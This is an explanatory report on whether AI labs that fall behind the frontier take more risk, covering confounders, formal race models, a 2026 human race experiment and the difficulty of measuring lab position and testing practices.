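# Does falling behind make AI labs reckless? Confounds and the comparisons that could settle it

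## The claim about trailing labs and the terms needed to test it

AI labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. At any time, a few labs are at the frontier, meaning their best models are about as capable as any in existence, and the others trail by months or more. Labs also differ in how they handle danger, including how long they test a model before release, which safeguards they add and how much they disclose. The labs that trail seem to take less care. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, a lab at the frontier, earned the highest grade, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. DeepSeek and Mistral are well behind the frontier, and xAI was behind it when the grades came out. Many people conclude that being behind makes a lab reckless.

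A lab is behind, or trailing, when its best model is clearly less capable than the strongest rival's on the same date. A lab is reckless when it takes more risk of harm than its own knowledge and its model's capability justify. Recklessness therefore depends on the model as well as the testing. Two weeks of testing may be enough for a model that can do little damage, but far too little for one that can break into computer networks by itself.

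### Why a lab that is behind might gamble

Suppose a lab has finished a model and must choose between testing it for two more months and releasing it now. A leader has little to gain from releasing now, since it already holds first place, and it puts a thriving business at risk if something goes wrong. A lab that is behind may be selling access at a loss while its rivals earn good margins. An early release could rescue that lab, and an accident would destroy a business that was shrinking anyway. Because the trailing lab has more to gain and less to lose, it tests less and releases sooner.

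Let F be the value to a lab of being at the frontier and V the value of its business if it waits. Let p be the chance that an early release takes the lab to the frontier, and q the chance that it causes an accident that wipes out the business. Releasing early is in the lab's own interest when p(F − V) is larger than qV. Suppose, for illustration, that F is 100, p is 10% and q is 5%. A trailing lab with V at 20 has an expected gain of 8 and an expected loss of 1, so it releases early. A leading lab with V at 95 has an expected gain of 0.5 and an expected loss of 4.75, so it waits. Neither calculation includes harm to people outside the company, so an early release can be in the lab's interest and still be reckless.

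The same calculation also shows where the claim is weak. A lab very far behind has almost no chance of reaching the frontier with one early release. If p drops to 1% in the illustration, the trailing lab's expected gain falls to 0.8 and the gamble is no longer worthwhile. A leader with a close rival may lose most of V by waiting, which gives it the same reasons to hurry as a trailing lab. Leaders can also face financial pressure to hurry. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, described OpenAI and Anthropic as under pressure to keep offering better models to justify multi-trillion-dollar valuations. The argument therefore works best for a lab that is behind but still within reach of the frontier. Even that lab could stop instead. *Pause from behind losing heroically* considers when a trailing developer would do so, and counts a valuable second place as a reason to keep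 going.

The claim matters because it bears on how large a lead is safe. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues for an American lead of 12 to 24 months over China, partly because a close race would press firms in both countries to release models without prudent testing. If being behind itself makes developers reckless, that lead could ease the pressure on the leader but make the laggard more dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) extends the worry to governments, whose officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were lagging behind a rival.

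### The labs

Seven labs appear repeatedly in the evidence. This report bases their positions on their 27 October 2026 scores on the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm. The index combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge into one score.

| Lab | Start | Owner | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021, by former OpenAI staff | Shareholders; on the Nasdaq exchange since November 2026 | 58, first |
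| OpenAI | 2015 | A nonprofit foundation controls it; Microsoft is a large shareholder | 57, second |
| Google DeepMind | 2010, as DeepMind; Google bought it in 2014 | Alphabet, Google's parent company | 50, third |
| Meta | 2013, as the research lab of Facebook | Meta, the listed company behind Facebook and Instagram | 50 or lower |
| xAI | 2023, by Elon Musk | SpaceX, Musk's rocket company | 50 or lower |
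| Mistral | 2023, in Paris | Its founders and outside investors | 32 or lower for its freely downloadable models |
| DeepSeek | 2023, in Hangzhou | The founder of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, and the fund's backing | 32 |

A claim that a lab is "trailing" needs a date, because the order of the labs changes within weeks. According to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026), xAI's new model in August scored 23 points higher than its Grok 4.3 and drew level with OpenAI, behind only Anthropic. In Artificial Analysis' 4 September ranking (2026), Meta had passed xAI, and Google was seventh, behind the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported that industry insiders doubted whether Google could catch up. Less than eight weeks later, Google was third.

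### Late drivers and trailing labs

Suppose an employer finds that staff who arrive late for work get more speeding fines than staff who arrive on time. Being late may make people drive faster. Or some people may be careless about most things, so they leave home late and speed even when they have time to spare. The fines fit both explanations, but getting up ten minutes earlier would slow down only the people who speed because they are late.

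Like the employer's finding, "trailing labs are more reckless" compares two groups, so a table of labs' positions and safety grades could establish it. Such a table can't establish that "trailing makes labs more reckless", because that claim is about what the same lab would do in a different position.

A *counterfactual* is what would have happened under a condition that did not hold, such as what the late driver would have done that same morning had she left on time. The effect of being behind is the difference between how a lab acts when behind and how the same lab would have acted at that time had it not been behind. Only one of the two ever happens, so researchers have to use a stand-in for the other, such as a different lab or the same lab a year earlier, and the stand-in can mislead in several ways.

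Carelessness in the driving example is a *confounder*, a factor that influences both position and risk-taking and so can create or hide a link between them. Country is an obvious possible confounder among AI labs. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts China's best models several months or more behind the American frontier, and lists US export controls on advanced chips and a shortage of capital among the constraints on Chinese labs. Country also shapes the rules a lab faces and what it customarily publishes. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. Being behind might explain that figure, but so might Chinese regulation or disclosure habits. Anthropic competes with these labs and cites the figure in a paper arguing for tighter chip controls.

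*Selection* is a link between being in a group and behaving a certain way that arises from who ends up in the group, regardless of how being in it affects them. If cautious employees take the train when they wake up late, the late employees who still drive will tend to be the bold ones, even though being late made nobody bolder. Similarly, a cautious lab that falls behind might stop building frontier models and drop out of the rankings. The trailing labs that remain would then look reckless as a group even if none of them had changed its conduct. Late entrants may also have less cautious founders, which would make trailing labs look reckless from the start.

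Sometimes a lab's caution or risk-taking changes its position, instead of its position changing how much risk it takes. This is *reverse causation*, and it can bias a comparison across labs in either direction. The essay *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* describes cautious labs losing ground while reckless ones race ahead. To the extent that this happens, more of the trailing labs will be careful ones, and the comparison will understate any harmful effect of being behind. If scandals drove customers and staff away from reckless labs, those labs would fall behind, and the comparison would overstate the effect.

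A *mediator* is a step through which being behind acts on risk-taking. If the late driver takes a dangerous back road to save time, the danger comes from being late, by way of the road. Similarly, a trailing lab might publish its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, to win users from stronger rivals. Anyone who downloads the weights can strip out the safeguards. If the lab published them in order to catch up, the added risk is part of the effect of being behind, and an analyst who subtracts it will underestimate that effect. If the lab would have published them anyway, the added risk is not an effect of being behind. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral defends open models on principle, as a check on the concentration of power. That statement does not settle which case applies, since a company can believe in a policy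 that also suits its market position.

### A causal diagram in words

A diagram helps show the possible influences. An arrow from one factor to another means that changing the first would change the second.

- Founders' attitudes → past caution, governance, position, risk-taking
- Past caution → position, risk-taking
- Governance → money, risk-taking
- Money → position, risk-taking
- Position → products, later money, risk-taking
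- Products → risk-taking

Founders choose when to enter the field, how carefully to work and what legal form the company takes. Past caution can slow a lab down, but the lab also keeps test teams and habits that affect its next release. Governance, meaning who can overrule whom inside a company and for what purpose, affects which investors will come in and whether anyone can stop a launch. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose alongside profit. Labs need money to buy the chips that determine their competitive position, and they can also spend it on safety tests. Raising that money can bring in investors who want quick returns.

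The claim about trailing labs is that a lab's position affects its risk-taking, either directly or through its products and later funding. In a causal diagram, these effects are arrows leading out of position, while each rival explanation starts with an arrow leading into it. For instance, founders' attitudes may both put a lab behind and make it reckless, even if its position has no effect on risk-taking. To measure the effect of being behind, an analyst has to block the routes into position, for example by comparing labs with similar founders and earlier funding, and leave open the routes out of it.

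Whether a factor is a confounder or a mediator depends on when it occurred. The money a lab raised two years ago helped set its position today, so it is a possible confounder. The revenue it lost this quarter because customers left for a better model is a mediator. A study that compares only labs with equal revenue today would therefore remove part of the effect it set out to measure. Risk-taking also changes roles over time, since a lab's conduct this year will be part of its past record of caution next year and could then be a confounder.

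### Three questions that people run together

The claim that falling behind makes labs reckless raises three questions: whether trailing labs are more reckless than leading ones, whether a given lab becomes more reckless when it falls behind, and whether it would become less reckless if it caught up. The answers can differ, and each matters for a different decision. A regulator choosing which company to inspect needs to know only which labs are more reckless now. Someone who wants to widen a lead needs to know how falling behind affects a lab.

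Comparing a trailing lab with the leader can give a different answer from comparing it with its own earlier behavior. Suppose a cautious lab tests each model for ten weeks while it leads and for eight weeks once it falls behind, and the new leader tests equally dangerous models for four. The trailing lab looks safer than the leader, even though falling behind made it less safe than it was. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports a similar pattern among human players. They chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, but the winners of the races had on average played less safely than the losers. Unsafe moves were faster, so players who took risks tended to finish ahead. The finding that players chose the unsafe option more often when behind came from an exploratory analysis and was statistically significant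 in only some versions of it.

Catching up may not reverse the effects of falling behind. A lab that has dissolved a test team would have to hire a new one, and may see no reason to while rivals stay close. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models competition between rival states, where catching up can even add to the danger because, under moderate hostility, the laggard holds back from a risky technology until it has drawn level. A real lab, xAI, returned to the frontier in August 2026, but other labs had overtaken it again by early September, which left little time for any change in its staffing or testing to show.

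## What race models and a 2026 experiment say about being behind

To test whether being behind makes labs reckless, researchers need a more exact claim, one that predicts how risk-taking should change as the gap to the leader widens.

Economists and political scientists have built formal models of races. In a typical model, a few players each choose how much risk to take, and the modellers look for an *equilibrium*, a set of choices where no player could do better by changing only its own. The models give different results for laggards, mostly because they make different assumptions about what a laggard can still win.

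### Weak teams and closely followed leaders

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus s, so precautions slow the team down. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

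A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. With n teams, the equilibrium safety level is

s = x / (en − e + 1),

up to the maximum of 1. With two teams and full enmity this comes to s = x/2. A team's chance of winning is then proportional to its score, x − s, and a win is worth s to it, so it maximises s(x − s), which peaks at x/2. For illustration, a team with a capability of 1.6 picks a safety level of 0.8 and runs a 20% risk of disaster if it wins. A team with a capability of 0.4 picks 0.2 and runs an 80% risk. The weak team would seldom win by being careful, so it gives up little by being careless.

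This matches the claim about trailing labs, because teams are more reckless the further behind they are, and no team is so far behind that it gives up. But the strong team still has the higher score, 0.8 against 0.2, and wins. Only the winner can cause a disaster in this model, so the weaker team's carelessness never hurts anyone, whereas a real lab can release a dangerous AI model without coming first.

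The result changes when every team knows every other team's capability. The leader's safety level then depends on its margin over the second team, Δ, and equals Δ/e, again up to 1. For example, with e = 0.5 and a lead of 0.1, if the leader picked a safety level of 0.5, the second team could win by going just below 0.4. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.4 to the second team, and letting the leader win would be worth only 0.25 (half of 0.5), so the second team would cut its precautions and win.

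To prevent this, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.2. The second team would then have to go below 0.1 to win, but it already gets 0.1 from letting the leader win. With a lead of 0.4 instead, the leader could keep its safety at 0.8. The narrower lead therefore raises the risk of disaster from 20% to 80%, and the leader takes the extra risk.

AI labs are closer to this second case, since independent testers publish scores for the major models. A study that compared a leader with the lab just behind it could find little difference, even if the close race had made both less careful. Researchers should record the leader's margin over the next lab, as well as how far behind the other labs are.

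### Laggards that gamble, wait or quit

In Stafford and colleagues' model of rival states, a laggard can also cause a disaster. Two states advance by chance from level 1 to level 3 in their knowledge of a technology. In each period, a state can wait or try to use the technology to win. At level 3, it can use the technology safely. Below that, it can use either the most powerful version it knows how to build or a weaker version it understands better.

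A state at level 2 can therefore get the performance of level 1 technology at low risk. For a lagging state at level 1, the weakest usable version is also the most powerful one it can build, so any action it takes is dangerous. Catching up would let it compete just as effectively with less risk.

Whether the laggard gambles on level 1 technology depends on enmity multiplied by the chance that using it settles the race, by victory or by disaster. Stafford and colleagues hold the disaster risks fixed, so a higher chance of settling the race means a better chance of winning it. Under the conditions they set out, the product has two thresholds. Above the upper threshold, the laggard gambles, and a race with a gap is more dangerous than a tie. Between the thresholds, the laggard waits, and a tie is more dangerous than a gap. At or below the lower threshold, neither state uses the technology until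 it is safe.

The lower threshold is twice the disaster risk of the careful version, and the upper one depends on the rest of the model. Suppose the careful version carries a 1% risk, which makes the lower threshold 0.02, and the upper threshold is 0.1. If level 1 technology has a 12% chance of settling the race and enmity is 0.9, their product is 0.108 and the laggard gambles. If enmity is 0.5 and the laggard is just as far behind, the product is 0.06 and it waits.

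"Close behind" in this model means having technology that could still win. A lab six months behind might be close in this sense if an early release could win over the market, while a lab three months behind might have no realistic way to win. Enmity may also vary among labs, since some founders would mind a particular rival's victory much more than others would. Stafford and colleagues found the same pattern when the harm falls only on whoever causes it, which is more like the position of a company facing a lawsuit or a ruined product.

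Their laggards can wait but can't quit, whereas those in Liu's (2023) *Hail Mary Pass* can quit. Two players pay a running cost to stay in a contest, and whoever is ahead may win the prize at any moment. Each can make steady progress or try a risky move that might carry it far forward or set it back. Liu found that the follower always takes the risky move while it stays in, even if the move is worse on average than steady progress. Steady progress is equally fast for both players, so a follower who plays steadily never closes the gap.

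Once the gap passes a certain size, the follower quits. That size grows without limit as the prize increases relative to the cost of competing. If AI labs behave like Liu's players, the larger the expected profits from AI, the further behind a lab can fall and still gamble. Quitting also creates the selection problem described earlier, since every follower still in the contest is gambling.

In Liu's model, the leader usually plays steadily, but it takes a risky move to push out a follower that is close to quitting if that move is somewhat better on average than steady progress, though not good enough to choose for its own sake. A large lead can therefore make the leader take more risk, whereas in the model of Armstrong and colleagues it makes the leader safer.

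### Risky research and risk of harm

Economics has a longer line of work on research competition. Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition When Firms Choose Variance*, gives conditions under which the leader picks a safe technology and the laggard a risky one, because the laggard has nothing to lose. Cabral and Anderson, in *Go for Broke or Play It Safe*, find that patient players play safe when far enough ahead and take risks when far enough behind. The paper also gives a condition under which both players take risks while neither is far ahead.

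A laggard may even choose research that is less likely to succeed. In *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000), the laggard picks a less promising path than the leader's because it is different. If both firms tried the same idea, they would tend to succeed or fail together, and the laggard would stay behind.

In these papers, as in Liu's, risk means variance, the spread between a player's good and bad outcomes. A lab that spends most of its budget on an untried design takes this kind of risk, and its investors lose money if the design fails. Recklessness is about the risk of harm. Releasing a powerful model after a week of testing can involve both kinds of risk, but many research gambles involve only the first. So evidence that trailing labs try stranger ideas wouldn't show that they test less. A lab with an unusual idea might even have less reason to skip tests, since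 it has another way to catch up.

The distinction also matters for labs that are far behind. In *Two Ways to the Top*, ordinary research costs the follower more the further it falls behind, while a "crazy" technology costs the same at any distance but is less likely to work. Once the gap is large enough, the follower switches to the crazy technology, and a single success puts it ahead of the leader. In Liu's model, the follower would instead quit at some point.

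Unlike that crazy technology, skipping safety tests saves a lab only a fixed amount of time, though it does the lab no more harm when it is far behind. Skipping two months of testing could close a two-month gap but would leave most of a one-year gap. By that reasoning, the temptation to skip tests should be strongest when the gap is about as long as the tests, while the temptation to try unusual research could keep growing as the gap widens.

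### The number of firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) focuses on how many firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In the model, each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. When more firms compete, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it does.

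When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, Dziuda says this is because a catastrophe would hit a firm even if it had dropped out, so it may as well try to win.

Giving each firm more resources makes a catastrophe less likely if there are fewer firms than the critical number, since the firms then have enough for both speed and safety. If there are more firms than that, extra resources make a catastrophe more likely.

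This can mislead anyone who follows the industry over several years. Only one lab can be first, so almost every new entrant adds a trailing lab. In this model, a new entrant also makes every firm less careful, including the leader. The number of trailing labs and recklessness would then rise together, even if no lab's behavior depended on its own position. Comparing labs on the same date avoids the problem because they all face the same number of rivals.

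The models with a leader and a laggard make these predictions:

| Model | Close behind | Far behind | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues, capabilities private | Less safe than a stronger team | Less safe still | Safest |
| Armstrong and colleagues, capabilities public | Pushes the leader to cut safety | Puts no pressure on the leader | Less safe the smaller its lead |
| Stafford and colleagues, high enmity | Gambles on risky technology | Waits | Also acts early, carefully or at full risk |
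| Liu | Gambles | Quits | Steady, but may gamble to push the follower out |
| Cabral and Anderson | May gamble, as may the leader | Gambles | Steady once far enough ahead |

In most of these models, a lab close behind takes more risk than a leader with a comfortable margin. Their predictions differ for labs that are far behind. If risk-taking rises and then falls as the gap widens, a study that fits a straight line to the relationship could find no effect. Studies would do better to separate close followers from distant ones, and leaders with a close rival from leaders without one.

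### An experiment with human players

Fernández Domingos and Han tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies developing a technology. In each round, both players chose a Safe or an Unsafe move at the same time. A Safe move advanced a player 1 step, and an Unsafe move 1.5 steps. The Unsafe move also earned 1.4 more points in that round, whatever the opponent did.

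Each race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, the race had a 20% chance of ending. The player with more steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

Unsafe moves raised a player's risk of a setback, which wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. The risk was the share of the player's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player in the 60% group who chose Unsafe half the time faced a 30% risk. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback.

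Under that last rule, a player who was certain to lose could choose Unsafe at no risk and collect the extra points. The rule gives players who are far behind nothing to lose, but anyone making the claim about labs needs to show, among other things, that trailing labs are in the same position. A trailing lab can still lose its customers or face a lawsuit if its model causes serious harm.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered two main hypotheses. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a player's taste for risk, measured by a separate choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe moves. But players chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups, and their choice of gamble didn't predict how they played.

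The 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The groups played on different dates and had different mixes of players, with South Africans making up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group. The level of risk may therefore not explain all of the difference in Unsafe play, which was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk.

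### What the position result shows

After the hypotheses failed, the researchers looked for other patterns in the 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round onwards. This exploratory analysis related each decision to both players' previous moves and to how many steps ahead the player was. Exploratory results need more caution than preregistered ones, because researchers who look at many patterns will find some by chance.

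The paper's title, which states that falling behind drives unsafe development, is based on a result from rounds that followed a Safe move by both players. The coefficient on each step of lead in those rounds was −0.296, with a p-value of 0.048. This means that if there were no relationship, a result at least this strong would occur 4.8% of the time. Researchers commonly treat p-values below 0.05 as significant.

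The coefficient is on a logarithmic scale. Raising e (about 2.718) to the power −0.296 converts it to an *odds ratio* of 0.74, where the odds are the chance that a player chooses Unsafe divided by the chance that the player doesn't. Each step ahead thus went with 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe, and each step behind with 34% higher odds. If level players chose Unsafe half the time, players one step ahead would choose it 43% of the time and players one step behind 57%.

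The estimate is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from an odds ratio of about 0.56 to just under 1, and an odds ratio of 1 would mean no relationship. The estimate also depends on adjusting for whether the player chose Unsafe in the first round. Without that adjustment, the coefficient is −0.238 and the p-value is 0.113. The preregistered model gives a coefficient of −0.286 and a p-value of 0.064.

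The relationship also reverses after other moves. The analysis includes an interaction of +0.466 (p = 0.011) between a player's lead and the player's own previous Unsafe move. An *interaction* is the amount by which one factor changes the effect of another. If a player had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the coefficient on each step of lead becomes −0.296 + 0.466 = +0.170. In that situation, players who were further ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again. Adding up the published coefficients for each possible previous round gives the following:

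| Previous round | Coefficient per step ahead | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | −0.296 | 0.74 |
| Player Safe, opponent Unsafe | −0.078 | 0.92 |
| Player Unsafe, opponent Safe | +0.170 | 1.19 |
| Both Unsafe | +0.205 | 1.23 |

The published figures aren't enough to calculate the uncertainty of the last three rows. But players chose Unsafe 58% of the time overall, so the two situations with a positive coefficient were the more common ones. The simpler analyses assume that position has the same effect after every kind of round. In those, the coefficient is slightly positive, at +0.106 or +0.065, and not significant at the usual level. Averaged over all situations, players who were behind were no more likely to choose Unsafe, so the paper's title is too strong for this evidence.

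The opponent's previous move predicted a player's choice much better than position did. In the simpler analysis with the first-round adjustment, players had 2.3 times the odds of choosing Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. This makes the position result harder to interpret, because an opponent's Unsafe moves also put a player behind. A player who copies the opponent will often be behind and choose Unsafe without caring about position. The analysis adjusts for the opponent's last move but not for earlier ones.

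Fernández Domingos and Han also built a simulation in which players followed one of four strategies, and it reproduced the broad differences among the three risk groups. One strategy always plays Safe, and another always plays Unsafe. The other two copy the opponent's last move and differ only in their first move. None of the four responds directly to how far ahead or behind a player is. The researchers describe the copying strategies as approximations of a more complicated rule that does depend on that distance. But the simulation can't show that players were responding to their position, because it reproduces the group differences without any such response.

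### Why the winners played less safely

Under the rules, the player with more Unsafe moves always finishes ahead, because both players in a race play the same number of rounds. Winners would therefore have the less safe record whatever effect position had on either player, so that record does not contradict a link between falling behind and Unsafe play.

Suppose a race lasts nine rounds. Ann chooses Unsafe in the first two rounds while Ben chooses Safe, which leaves Ben one step behind. Each of them then chooses Unsafe in four of the remaining seven rounds. Ann finishes with six Unsafe moves and 12 steps, and Ben with four Unsafe moves and 11 steps. Suppose also that Ben would have chosen Unsafe only twice in those seven rounds if he had been level. Falling behind then doubled his Unsafe moves in those rounds, but he still lost and made fewer Unsafe moves than Ann overall.

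The same process can hide an effect of being behind in the round-by-round data. Players who like Unsafe moves get ahead by making them and then keep making them, so the players who are behind include many who prefer to play safely. These preferences are a confounder that pushes the result in the opposite direction from the effect the researchers were looking for. This may be why the coefficient after two Safe moves went from −0.238 to −0.296 once the analysis adjusted for the first move. One move is a crude measure of someone's preferences, though, so the adjustment probably removes only part of the confounding.

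Players' positions in the experiment resulted from their own and their opponents' choices, not from random assignment. The researchers therefore warn against reading the results for previous moves as causal effects. The same caution applies to position, which is the sum of all previous moves.

### A version with random head starts

A new experiment could fix this by assigning head starts at random. Before the first round, a computer would choose one player in each pair and add 0, 1 or 8 steps to that player's total. Both players would see the result and know that it was random. On average, the players who started behind would then be as careful by nature as those who started level or ahead, so any difference in their first moves, beyond chance, would come from their position.

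Head starts of 1 and 8 steps would separate being close behind from being far behind. A player who always chose Unsafe against a Safe opponent would gain half a step per round. Closing a 1-step gap would take two rounds, and every race lasts at least that long. An 8-step gap would take 16 rounds, and only about 9% of races would last that long.

The first move gives the cleanest comparison because neither player has yet reacted to the other, but it provides only one decision per player. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in Unsafe first moves from 50% to 57%, the researchers would need between 700 and 800 players in each group. The original analysis had 338 in total. They could also compare the share of Unsafe moves over the first five rounds, which every pair plays. That would measure the full effect of a head start, including the players' reactions to each other, and would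 need fewer players.

*Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps* advises a contestant with a large handicap to choose the most variable option, so in such an experiment, players 8 steps behind should gamble at least as much as players 1 step behind. Liu's model predicts that distant followers would quit, but players in the original game could not. Offering half the pairs a small payment for leaving would show whether distant followers take more risk only because they have to stay.

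Starting behind may also feel different from falling behind. In another group, the computer could give one player the extra steps after the third round, once both players have had time to settle into a way of playing. Researchers could then compare each player's moves before and after the change, using pairs whose positions the computer left alone to account for how play changes over time anyway.

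The most important change would be to let setbacks hit losers as well as winners in half of the races, with the same formula for the risk. If players who were behind chose Unsafe more often only under the original rule, the likely reason would be that the rule protected them from the consequences. If they did so under both rules, the result would be better evidence about AI labs, but the players would still be volunteers competing for £2, so studies of real competitors in sport, finance and science would also be needed.

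## Measuring which labs are behind and which are reckless

The players in that experiment could see exactly how many steps separated them. AI labs have no exact measure of the gap between them, and whether a lab counts as behind can depend on who is measuring.

### Capability rankings

Most measures of a lab's position compare models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, used earlier to rank the seven labs, is one example. Epoch AI, a research organization, combines a different set of benchmarks into its Capabilities Index, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 scores 150. The website Arena instead asks visitors to compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, then turns the votes into Elo ratings like those of chess players.

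In March 2026, OpenAI ranked first on Epoch's index but fourth on Arena, so a study's choice of ranking would have determined whether it classed OpenAI as the leader or a follower. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives that month's Arena ratings as 1,503 for Anthropic, 1,495 for xAI, 1,494 for Google and 1,481 for OpenAI. On Epoch's index, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, scored 157.7, more than any rival's model at the time. Arena's order also depended on small differences. By the standard Elo formula, the 22-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means that voters prefer the higher-rated model 53% of the time.

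A lab's position can even change because the testers change the test. On 7 June, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was 4 points behind the best model on the Artificial Analysis index, according to the copy of the scores in MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026). On 16 June, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced a new version that gives more weight to multi-step tasks a model carries out by itself. On that version, the same Gemini model was 10 points behind the best available model and only 2 points ahead of DeepSeek's. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* shows that more than half of the tests were new again by late November. Researchers therefore can't join scores from different versions into a history of a lab's position.

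Small gaps may also be noise. In late May, Epoch put OpenAI's best model at 159.4 (uncertainty range 155.8 to 167.5) and Anthropic's at 156.2 (153.1 to 164.1). Those ranges overlap too much to tell which lab was ahead. Mistral was clearly behind, since its best model scored 39 on the Artificial Analysis index in early June and the leader scored 61.

### From points to months

Researchers often convert a gap in points into months. One method is to look up when the frontier first reached the trailing lab's score. GLM-5.1, which Z.ai released on 7 April 2026, scores 149.9 on Epoch's index, about the same as GPT-5, which came out eight months earlier. Another method is to divide the gap by the frontier's speed, which Epoch AI puts at 14 points a year since September 2024. GLM-5.1 was 7.8 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro, or nearly seven months. The two estimates differ by about a month here, but they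 can differ by more when the frontier jumps or speeds up.

The choice of benchmarks matters more. Several analysts have estimated how far the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses the Artificial Analysis index and puts the lag at 3.4 months. *How far behind are open models* uses 17 benchmarks and puts it at 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 on private ones, whose questions are secret. The last two also report opposite trends, one with the gap shrinking since December 2024 and the other with it growing since January 2025.

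Public benchmarks can be less reliable than private ones because labs can train on the public questions, deliberately or by accident. This raises their scores without making their models much more useful. If trailing labs do this more than leaders, public rankings make them look closer to the frontier than they are.

Labs' positions also change quickly. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 topped its index for about a year from March 2023, but that no model since has led for much more than three months. A lab could be ahead when it starts testing a model and behind when it finishes. A study should therefore record the lab's position on the day it decided how long to test, which may be well before the release.

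### Models that the public can't use

Until 8 April 2026, Meta's best model on Epoch's index was Llama 4 Maverick, at 133.1. It was almost 25 points behind the leader, or 21 months at the frontier's usual speed. That day, Meta released Muse Spark, which scores 155.1, and the gap fell to about two months. Before the release, Meta's engineers had been working with a better model than the public could see, and any decisions they made about testing it would have reflected that.

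Leading labs hold models back too. On 16 June, Anthropic's Fable 5 topped the Artificial Analysis index with 60 points, but nobody could use it because the US Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to suspend access. Excluding Fable 5 cuts Anthropic's lead over OpenAI from 5 points to 1. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request before releasing it to the public on 9 July.

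These errors will tend to put careful labs in the trailing group, because a lab that holds back a strong model for more testing looks further behind in public rankings than it is. Researchers could correct for this later by dating each model from when the lab finished training it, if the lab discloses that date.

### Prices, revenue and beliefs

The argument that trailing labs gamble depends on how much a lab's business is worth if it waits, and capability is only a rough guide to that. In June, DeepSeek's V4 Pro was 12 points behind Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on capability, but it cost $0.04 per task on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with $1.78 for Opus. A lab with many customers for cheap models may have a lot to lose from an accident, even if it never reaches the frontier.

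Revenue is a more direct measure of competitive pressure, but it reacts slowly because customers may stay with a product for months after a better one appears. Weak AI sales also put less pressure on Google and Meta, which can pay for AI with advertising money, than on a lab that depends on its next round of funding.

Where a lab's leaders think they stand matters most, since they act on that belief even when it's wrong. They know their own unreleased models but have to guess at their rivals'. Internal messages and board papers from the time of a decision would be the best evidence of this belief. Interviews are weaker evidence, because chief executives have reason to sound confident when they are raising money and threatened when they want government help.

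Without such documents, researchers could count a lab as behind only when two indexes that use different tests both show it at least three months behind. They could leave out labs on which the indexes disagree, such as OpenAI in March. That would shrink an already small sample, but the result would no longer depend on which index they chose.

### Signs of recklessness

Time spent on testing before release is the measure closest to the claim, since a lab in a hurry can save time by testing less. But outsiders rarely know when testing began, and labs run some tests while a model is still training. Better tools can also make testing faster without making it less thorough.

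The release date can also mislead, because a lab's own staff may use a model long before the public does. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". No other company revealed how its outside tests related to internal use, so the others may do the same or worse.

System cards are easier to track. Anyone can check whether a lab published one with the model, weeks later or never. But a lab that published no card may still have run tests, and a long card may describe tests that were too easy. Legal deadlines also affect what labs publish. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. A lab that faces no deadline may publish less without taking more risk.

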